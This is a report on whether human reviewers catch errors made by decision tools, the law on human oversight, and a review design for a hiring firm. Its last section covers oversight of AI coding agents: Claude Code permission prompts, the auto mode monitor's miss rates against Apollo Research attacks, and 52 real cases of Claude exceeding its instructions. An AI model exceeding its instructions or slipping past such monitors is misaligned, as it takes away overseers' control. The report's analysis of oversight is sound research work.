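When the radiologist sees the shadow, the odds rise from 1/4 to 4 × 1/4 = 1, or a 50 per cent chance. The AI then reports a finding that is also four times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. If that finding were independent of the shadow, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But if the AI has responded to the same shadow, the chance is still 50 per cent.

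A recruiter makes this mistake if she notices a two-year gap in an applicant's work history, sees that the tool has flagged him, and concludes she has two reasons for concern. The tool may have flagged him because of the same gap.

A reviewer who gives good advice too little weight loses only some of its benefit, but one who counts the same evidence twice can do worse than she would have without the advice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They calculate that a person who perfectly combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own judgement would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI, scoring 0.88 against 0.85 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing.

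The researchers had no definitive diagnoses to compare participants' answers with, so they used the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists who had seen the clinical histories. Part of the benefit of clinical history may therefore be that it led participants to agree with the five, whether or not the five were correct.

Trials in breast-cancer screening have had better results. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored one group's mammograms for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. Two radiologists read every image in the comparison group. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.0 in the comparison group. The software group required 44 per cent fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

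When screening finds more cancers, some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, so a higher count does not by itself prove that fewer were missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted cancers that appeared between screenings, and found 82 in the group screened with AI and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the software did not cause many more misses.

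In ordinary screening, the software's help can therefore outweigh the harm that unmarked cancers caused in the earlier mammography experiment. But no group in the Swedish trial relied on the software alone, so the trial doesn't show whether radiologists improved or worsened the results when they disagreed with the software.

### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

In the radiology experiment and the Swedish trial, people who saw a tool's output also received different information from those who didn't. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) kept the information the same and changed only its supposed source. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and randomly chose whether to say the mark came from a colleague or an AI system.

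The mark was always wrong. In one version the student had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved 8, and in the other the student had answered one correctly and deserved 2. A checklist on the page showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark before giving their own.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who believed it came from AI ended up 1.6 points away. The difference was 14 per cent in the raw averages and 22 per cent after adjusting for subject, region and teachers' characteristics. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

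An overly harsh mark is like a false alarm, because the person deserved a better result. If recruiters behave like these teachers, they may be slower to correct a wrongly flagged application when the flag came from software than when it came from a colleague. The Maryland judges, by contrast, resisted advice that was too harsh. Reviewers in different jobs may fail to catch different errors, so Pell should test her own reviewers on both false alarms and misses.

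The label was a small part of the problem. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark. Even when teachers could see a colleague's harsh mark and the checklist, they were still nearly 1.5 points away. Any suggested mark, whoever supplied it, seems to have kept teachers from moving all the way to the fair mark. Some may also have had their own reasons for giving a different mark, such as rewarding effort.

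Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers asked about these perceptions only after the teachers had graded, so the teachers may partly have been justifying decisions they had already made. The researchers also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more competent.

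Each teacher in this test judged one exercise, the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, and no student received the mark. In real grading, teachers with 30 essays to finish and no checklist might rely on AI more, or they might think harder because the mark would affect a student.

### Whether overrides usually help

The best argument for human overrides is that a tool cannot use evidence it never receives. If a caller says that a child has bruises, no improvement to a model of family history will take the bruises into account. The argument is even stronger when the tool is faulty. Allegheny County's workers had no warning that the scores were wrong, and they could not have learned it from the tool's accuracy in earlier tests. Their judgment was useful because it did not depend on the same database search as the tool.

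Overrides could still be worth allowing even if their average success rate is low. A firm might accept several needless investigations to stop one embezzler, as long as the investigations are cheap and an innocent applicant can still be hired. The average also combines skilled and unskilled reviewers. If one judge in ten does better than the algorithm, a court that banned overrides would lose the benefit of that judge's knowledge.

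Critics of overrides can reply that extra information helps only if the reviewer knows when it matters. The hiring managers had met the applicants and the judges could see the defendants in court, yet most of them did worse when they departed from the tool. Extra information can be a nervous manner or a shocking detail, which deserves little weight but is hard for people to discount.

Fogliato and colleagues mention a similar pattern in business. In several studies of pricing and stock ordering, staff who overrode automated systems lowered overall performance. But shop managers could improve on the software when they considered factors it left out, such as the cost of handling goods in the store.

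The broadest evidence mostly supports the critics. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

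This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when advice about it is wrong. So when a firm buys a tool because it is more accurate than its staff, those staff are the reviewers least likely to improve on it.

Vaccaro and colleagues set a demanding standard, because a combination of people and AI can do better than people alone, as it did on average in their analysis, and still fail by doing worse than the AI alone. The comparison with people alone may matter more to a firm that isn't legally or morally free to let software decide. Many of the experiments used members of the public and systems that are now several years old.

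A newer experiment produced a different ranking. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social-science results could be reproduced. Researchers who used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than researchers without AI. Checking a published study takes many steps and a lot of judgement, so it is closer to fully investigating an applicant than to accepting or rejecting a score.

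The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because overrides can help when the reviewer has found information the tool lacked and can do harm when she merely feels differently about the same facts. A firm can separate these cases by asking what new evidence, if any, each override relied on, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If overrides based on new evidence prove right and the others do no better than chance, the firm has a reason to restrict only those without new evidence.

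### Independent information

In studies of professionals, independent information is the best supported of the conditions that might make review work. Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether radiologists saw a patient's clinical history and found that it made them more accurate, but it helped about as much without the AI as with it. Their study shows that extra information improves professionals' judgement, but not that it helps them spot an AI's errors.

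The Allegheny evidence bears more directly on that question but is less conclusive. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe access to the call and the original records was a key reason for the workers' success. They discussed the arrangement with county staff, but they could not test their explanation by withholding the records from some workers. The evidence that the best bail judges used private information is also only suggestive.

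The tool in Allegheny County displayed a score without the data behind it. If it had displayed "previous reports: 0", a worker who knew the family might have noticed the fault at once. Another worker might have trusted the summary and not opened the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their data cannot show which is more likely.

### Experience

Comparisons of experienced and inexperienced reviewers have produced mixed results, and researchers cannot assign experience at random. In the tumour-cell experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the radiology data and found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit from it.

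Experience of doing the job without a tool may matter more than years in the profession. Many of Allegheny County's workers had learned to read family records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its launch would do as well, but they had no data to answer this. The question matters more each year a tool is in use, because the staff who have worked without it leave.

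### Feedback

None of these studies randomly assigned which professionals regularly learned how their overrides had turned out, so the case for feedback is an inference. It seems reasonable, since a judge who never learns the results of her overrides can't easily discover that they are no better than chance.

But information about outcomes may not be enough. The health technology site DHInsights describes an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and her colleagues. Doctors saw patients whom an AI had classified by sensitivity to a treatment. In one version, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The doctors saw these results but did not recognise that the treatment was useless. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier experiment.

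The doctors had the evidence but probably did not compare patients who received the treatment with patients who did not. A reviewer who receives a list of bad hires could make the same mistake. To learn whether her overrides help, she also needs to know what happened in similar cases when she followed the tool.

### Time and motivation

In the tumour-cell experiment, time pressure made people rely more on the AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the chance to inspect the records helped child-welfare workers, but nobody compared hurried workers with unhurried ones, so any effect of time pressure on them is an inference.

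Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a financial incentive for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the results. If the radiologists' main problem was misjudging how far the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, more effort would not necessarily correct it.

### Authority and accountability

Reviewers need the power to override a tool, but studies of professionals offer little direct evidence on how much power works best. Allegheny County's workers could ignore an ordinary score on their own but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flag. They seem to have handled wrong scores well and wrong flags less well. The approval rule may be the reason, since it makes following a wrong flag easier than challenging it. But flags also went to the highest-scoring reports, and only 41 flags were wrong, so this is only weak evidence that the rule made the difference.

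Accountability has more support from laboratory research. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), in which automation bias fell when people were accountable for their performance. If Albright's explanation is right, recommendations weakened that accountability in Kentucky by giving judges something to blame. A manager who tells reviewers they are responsible for the outcome, but criticises them only for departing from the tool, may therefore get more agreement with the tool without any more checking.

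## Setting up human review so that errors are caught

Professionals correct some of a tool's errors and add others, so an organisation should decide whether it wants human review before working out how to run it. Many laws and policies make that decision in advance by requiring a person to be involved. Ben Green, who also co-wrote the online experiments with defendants and borrowers, criticises these requirements.

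### The case against requiring review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, no policy required an agency to test whether people could oversee a tool before launching it.

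He argues that people mostly can't do what these documents ask. They judge the quality of predictions badly, override good advice as well as bad, and give more weight to whatever the tool measures. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. If reviewers are this unreliable, requiring human review does harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its faults.

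In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

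Green would therefore require the agency to justify using the tool, show by experiment that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. He would leave a decision mainly to software if the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and to people alone if neither is true. If only one is true, people would decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the tool helped.

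### The case for keeping a person involved

Much of the evidence against reviewers comes from experiments in which they had little information that the tool lacked. Green acknowledges the main exception, the Allegheny County call workers, who had other sources. Waiting for proof also has a drawback, because people who decide without a tool make errors too.

Human review is also needed to correct mistakes in individual cases, however accurate the tool is on average. If a database matches an applicant to someone else's record, she needs a person who will listen to her explanation and can change the result. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a person subject to a significant decision made by software alone must be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Green objects that such rights put the work on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack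 the knowledge or means to use them. This is a good reason to have a person review a rejection before it takes effect.

Regulators also want a person to be responsible, since nobody can question or discipline a piece of software. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that human oversight cannot compensate for a defective tool and should be one safeguard among several.

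Ruth Pell can accept both arguments. Her firm should have someone review every rejection, because the applicant is entitled to an answer from a person. It should not claim that its reviewers catch the tool's errors until it has tested whether they do.

Green also objects that effective review makes it harder to argue for abandoning a tool that is unjust even when it is accurate. An organisation therefore has to decide whether to use the tool at all before it designs the review.

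### When the reviewer takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the overseer protects the system and the people who built it by taking the blame.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that federal investigators also faulted Uber for not doing enough to keep her attention on the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

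Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" when officers arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green points out that the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and that the chief and the suppliers had more control over its use than the detective did.

Observers don't always blame the person, though. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* presented participants with biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and health care. They held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had advised her, roughly as they did if a human had. Their answers may not predict what an employer or prosecutor will do after a real disaster.

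A firm can reduce the risk of scapegoating by writing down who controls what. The reviewer can answer for reading the file and giving a reason. Her manager should answer for the number of files she receives, and the tool's owner for its miss rate.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Suppliers must design them so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A firm could meet all these conditions and its reviewers could still miss most errors.

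These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then will fall under the new requirements only if their design changes substantially, and the regulation doesn't define "substantial", according to the law firm COBALT's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A firm could therefore use an old screening tool for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

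Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A firm therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee give final approval.

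Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026, UK law has generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, where it used to prohibit them with exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a firm needs to know what counts as meaningful.

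The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (draft guidance, March 2026) sets out five criteria for human review. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. She has to do this for every person, because spot checks leave the unchecked cases with no human involvement. The firm should also record what the reviewer did. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said final guidance was due later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice.

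The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

The EDPS sets a more demanding standard, though it says it is not interpreting the law. It considers oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A reviewer who reads every file carefully and corrects nothing might meet the ICO's five criteria but would fail this test if the tool had made errors.

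### Which cases to send, and how many an hour

Pell should send a person every case in which the tool's output could lose someone a job. She should also send cases that fall into the tool's known gaps, such as applicants with foreign work histories. She can't rely on the tool to pick these out, because a system may have no way to hand over a case it is unfit to judge, as the EDPS warns. A simple rule based on the application form, such as "worked abroad since 2020", is safer.

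Pell should review a random sample of the cleared files to test the tool and its reviewers. It should not rely on the sample to protect individual applicants, because the review won't catch errors in the other files, and those errors may already have done harm before anyone sees the pattern.

Reviewers also need enough time, and how much depends on the task. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the driver is breaking the law. It also describes Polish employment advisers who could override a tool that sorted job seekers into categories. But they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

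Pell can find a suitable pace by giving reviewers files with known answers at different speeds. Suppose they catch 15 per cent of bad files at twelve files an hour, 50 per cent at five and 52 per cent at four. With the same mix of files, reviewers working at five an hour would catch 39 per cent more bad files each hour than at twelve, and 20 per cent more than at four. Five an hour is then the best of these three paces, although a target of twelve would look more productive because reviewers would finish more files.

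### What the reviewer sees first

Seeing an automated suggestion first can influence a professional's own judgement. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from around 80 per cent to about 22 per cent among less experienced radiologists and to 45 per cent among the most experienced. The 80 per cent figure comes from cases with correct suggestions, so the drop overstates the harm compared with having no suggestion.

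Having reviewers record their own view before seeing the tool's output helped somewhat in Green and Chen's experiment on assessing defendants and borrowers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the advice or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective methods least, so a staff satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between them.

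Deciding before seeing the AI's findings can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional view first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

The method therefore suits a reviewer whose main weakness is following the tool too readily. It does the most harm when the tool is much better than she is, because she will then reject more good advice. Pell can reduce that harm by requiring an investigation whenever the reviewer and the tool disagree, instead of automatically accepting either judgment.

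### Recommendations, confidence and explanations

A tool can present evidence to the reviewer or recommend a decision. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared software that listed information about the options with software that recommended a choice, in a simulated military task where 18 participants chose which enemy unit to engage. When the software was more reliable, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a choice than if it only listed information.

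A screen in Pell's firm could show "no company of this name in the register for 2021 to 2023" instead of "high risk: reject". The reviewer can check the first message with one telephone call, but can do little with the second except agree or disagree.

Displaying a system's current confidence helped pilots in one simulator study. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with a system that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others saw its confidence as it changed. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

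A recruiter reading a file does not get the quick feedback that the pilots got from the aircraft. In a test by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people who saw an AI system's confidence followed its advice more selectively, but their decisions were no more accurate. A confidence figure is also misleading if the tool reports high confidence in a wrong answer. For example, an applicant who has learned to beat the tool may get a clearance marked "98 per cent certain".

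Explanations often make wrong advice more persuasive. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. Green cites other experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice, or seeing how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors.

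Language models add another problem because they can give a fluent explanation for any answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of such models' answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own level of confidence brought people's estimates closer to the model's actual accuracy.

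The EDPS also cites more favourable research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. Explanations probably help most when they make an answer quicker to check. For example, a message that an applicant's degree is dated two years before the college opened would speed up the check, but a chart of the weights the tool gave to 40 variables would not.

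### Practice with the tool's failures

Reviewers check a tool more carefully when they have seen it fail than when they have only been told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. All were told that the software could be wrong, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked more of the relevant readings than the others before accepting a diagnosis, though still fewer than they needed to. Participants who eventually followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

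The experiment was small and measured checking over a short period. Its participants also practised with wrong diagnoses, so it offers less guidance on cases where software raises no alarm. Recruiters who train on a file with a false flag may not learn to check clearances more carefully.

Warnings can still have some effect in hiring. In *Check the Box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to choose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who had read about possible system errors checked more of the underlying information than those who had read only general information.

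General education about AI looks less promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult a language model's advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half could consult the same advice without the errors. Doctors with access to the flawed advice scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

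Seeded errors let reviewers keep practising after training. The EDPS recommends the seeded X-ray images that airports use, because unpredictable tests and immediate feedback keep officers engaged. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested a related idea on 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners searched a batch of simulated bags with few threats, then a batch in which half the bags contained a threat and they got immediate feedback, then another batch with few threats. They found a larger share of the threats in the last batch than in the first. Everyone did the batches in the same order, so ordinary practice may explain some of the gain.

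Pell could copy this by starting each week with six old files, three of them bad, and telling the reviewer the answer after each one. This would take about an hour.

### Who answers for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave 181 participants simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They held some participants accountable for accurate decisions or overall performance, others for response speed or keeping a marker on target, and the rest for nothing specific. People accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed did not help.

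The result fits a failure in Australia that the EDPS describes. Between 2016 and 2019, the Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many approved them without checking properly because targets rewarded the number issued.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. In the flight simulation with the false fire warning, Mosier and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis and had not randomly assigned pilots to feel that way. Professionals may already expect to answer for their work, in which case an experimenter's reminder would add little.

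*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students were asked to identify targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

In the hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more. A bonus for accuracy did not help the people who checked emissions figures in a 2025 study by Beck and colleagues. Telling reviewers that they are responsible, or paying them a small bonus, therefore seems too weak. Requiring reviewers to discuss particular files with someone who knows the answers is closer to what Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested, though nobody seems to have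 compared these methods directly on a risk tool.

Employers also need to support accuracy in daily work, not just in training. In the European Commission's 2025 experiment with hiring and lending professionals, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a recruiter is trained to be accurate but their manager asks every Monday about unfilled vacancies, they will probably give priority to filling them.

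### A second reviewer

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unreported problems.

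The gain from a second reviewer depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first reviewer catches half of the 40 bad risks among the cleared files. An equally good second reviewer who works independently would catch ten of the remaining 20. If she sees "cleared by tool and first reviewer" on the files and catches only a tenth of those 20, she adds two. Reading all 9,350 files again costs $187,000 either way, which is $18,700 per extra catch if she finds ten and $93,500 if she finds two.

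The EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first one's decision and having two reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers. Separate decisions are better at preventing one mistake from spreading. The AI Act requires something similar for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

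A second opinion is most worthwhile where an error would be serious and there are few cases. In Pell's firm, those cases are proposed rejections rather than clearances.

### A set-up for Ruth Pell's firm

Pell's reviewers receive one mixed queue of 2,250 files a year. It contains all 650 flagged files, 1,500 cleared files chosen at random, and 100 seeded errors, which are all bad risks. Reviewers know that the queue contains seeded errors but not which files they are.

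The software hides its output until the reviewer has read the file and recorded any concerns. She reads no more than five files an hour. If the tool flagged the file, the screen then shows her the specific evidence behind the flag, without a recommendation or a confidence figure. She investigates every flagged file by contacting former employers and colleges, and investigates her own concerns even if the tool cleared the applicant. If the file is a seeded error, the software identifies it as one after her review, before she contacts anyone.

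Bad files are also more common in the mixed queue, at nearly one in eight compared with one in 234 among the cleared files alone, so reviewers are less likely to get used to finding nothing.

A second investigator, who doesn't know what the first decided, examines every proposed rejection and 60 flagged applicants whom the first approved. The table assumes that investigators recognise 95 per cent of flagged bad risks, catch half of the bad risks among cleared files on first reading, and wrongly suspect one good applicant in a hundred.

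| Work | Files a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First readings at five an hour | 2,250 | 450 |
| Investigations of flagged files | 650 | 650 |
| Investigations of concerns about cleared files | 18 | 18 |
| Second investigations (160 rejections, 60 approvals) | 220 | 220 |
| Total | | 1,338 |

At $120 an hour, this costs about $161,000 a year, less than reading every cleared file once.

The seeded errors also help Pell interpret the sample of cleared files. If reviewers catch 50 of the 100 seeded errors, they are probably finding about half of the real bad risks too. If they find three bad risks among the 1,500 files, the sample probably contains about six. That suggests about 37 among all the cleared files, close to the 40 in the tool's approval. If they find eight, the estimate rises to about 100, and Pell would need to re-test the tool. Both estimates are too low if real deception is harder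 to spot than the seeded errors.

Before launch, Pell tries the arrangement on files from 2025, for which she already knows the answers. She also writes down which results would make her change it:

- **Reviewers catch fewer than 40 of the 100 seeded errors.** If they really catch half, this will happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Pell then looks at how long they spent on the files they missed. Two-minute readings suggest too much work or too little interest, while full readings suggest that the file lacks the evidence they need.
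- **The second investigator finds four or more bad risks among the 60 approvals.** If investigators recognise 95 per cent of bad risks, she should find about one. If they let half through, she will find at least four about 98 per cent of the time.

The second result matters because approving a bad risk is expensive. If the firm rejected all 650 flagged applicants without review, it would lose 490 good ones, which would cost it $245,000. Reviewing the flagged files costs about $120,000 in staff time, so it saves money only if investigators approve no more than about 12 of the 160 bad risks. The second investigator's sample of 60 is too small to distinguish 8 such approvals from 12, and Pell should enlarge it if she finds two or three.

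If the review loses money, Pell should redesign the investigations or restrict the tool to jobs where a bad hire could do serious harm, rather than reject applicants automatically. The $500 the firm loses with each good applicant doesn't include what the applicant loses, and in the UK or the EU the firm would need legal grounds and safeguards for rejecting people by software alone.

She can stop the first readings of cleared files more easily, because no applicant depends on them for a fair hearing. If a redesigned version also catches fewer than 40 seeded errors in 100, she should end the readings. The 300 hours they take could instead go to full investigations of 300 cleared files, which is enough for a rough check on the tool. She should also amend the tool's approval to say that nobody is reliably catching its misses, so that recruiters don't assume somebody is.

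## How AI developers check their own tools and agents

Ruth Pell's reviewers read five files an hour. A programmer who works with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions a day, often while doing something else. AI companies build these agents and use them heavily. They rely on people to approve the agents' actions and review the code the agents write, on test environments that are supposed to be cut off from the internet, and on software that monitors the agents.

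### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

A high approval rate, like a low override rate, proves little by itself, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything. But people have many more reasons to reject a plan than to stop a routine command.

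Developers can learn more about a check by planting errors and counting how many it catches. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really have run. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which a language model checks each proposed action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

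The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that these requests would be a reliable safeguard only if ordinary users were far more careful than the testers.

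Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Many users also avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the requests that people saw.

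Auto mode makes errors too, and Anthropic has published several miss rates for it:

| Test cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, after improvements to auto mode | 7% |

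The first test is the most realistic and the least precise. It covered only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Those cases were all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the rate could also be higher for actions nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

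In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for several types of account, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if reviewers do more than click "approve", for example by looking up what a command would delete before allowing it.

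### Approval and interruption with experience

People approve fewer individual actions as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in more turns, about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

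Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

That may be right, but an interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it doesn't measure what the interruptions achieved. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons Anthropic listed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, and that difference may explain part of the change.

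Interrupting an agent is also too late if it has already done something irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its platform for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. A firm could require a person's approval for only those four, and the person might then read each request properly. The firm would need to test whether its software correctly identifies irreversible actions.

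### Reviewing code written with AI

Programmers normally check each other's work before it goes into use. One submits a proposed change to shared code, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study that followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

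By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
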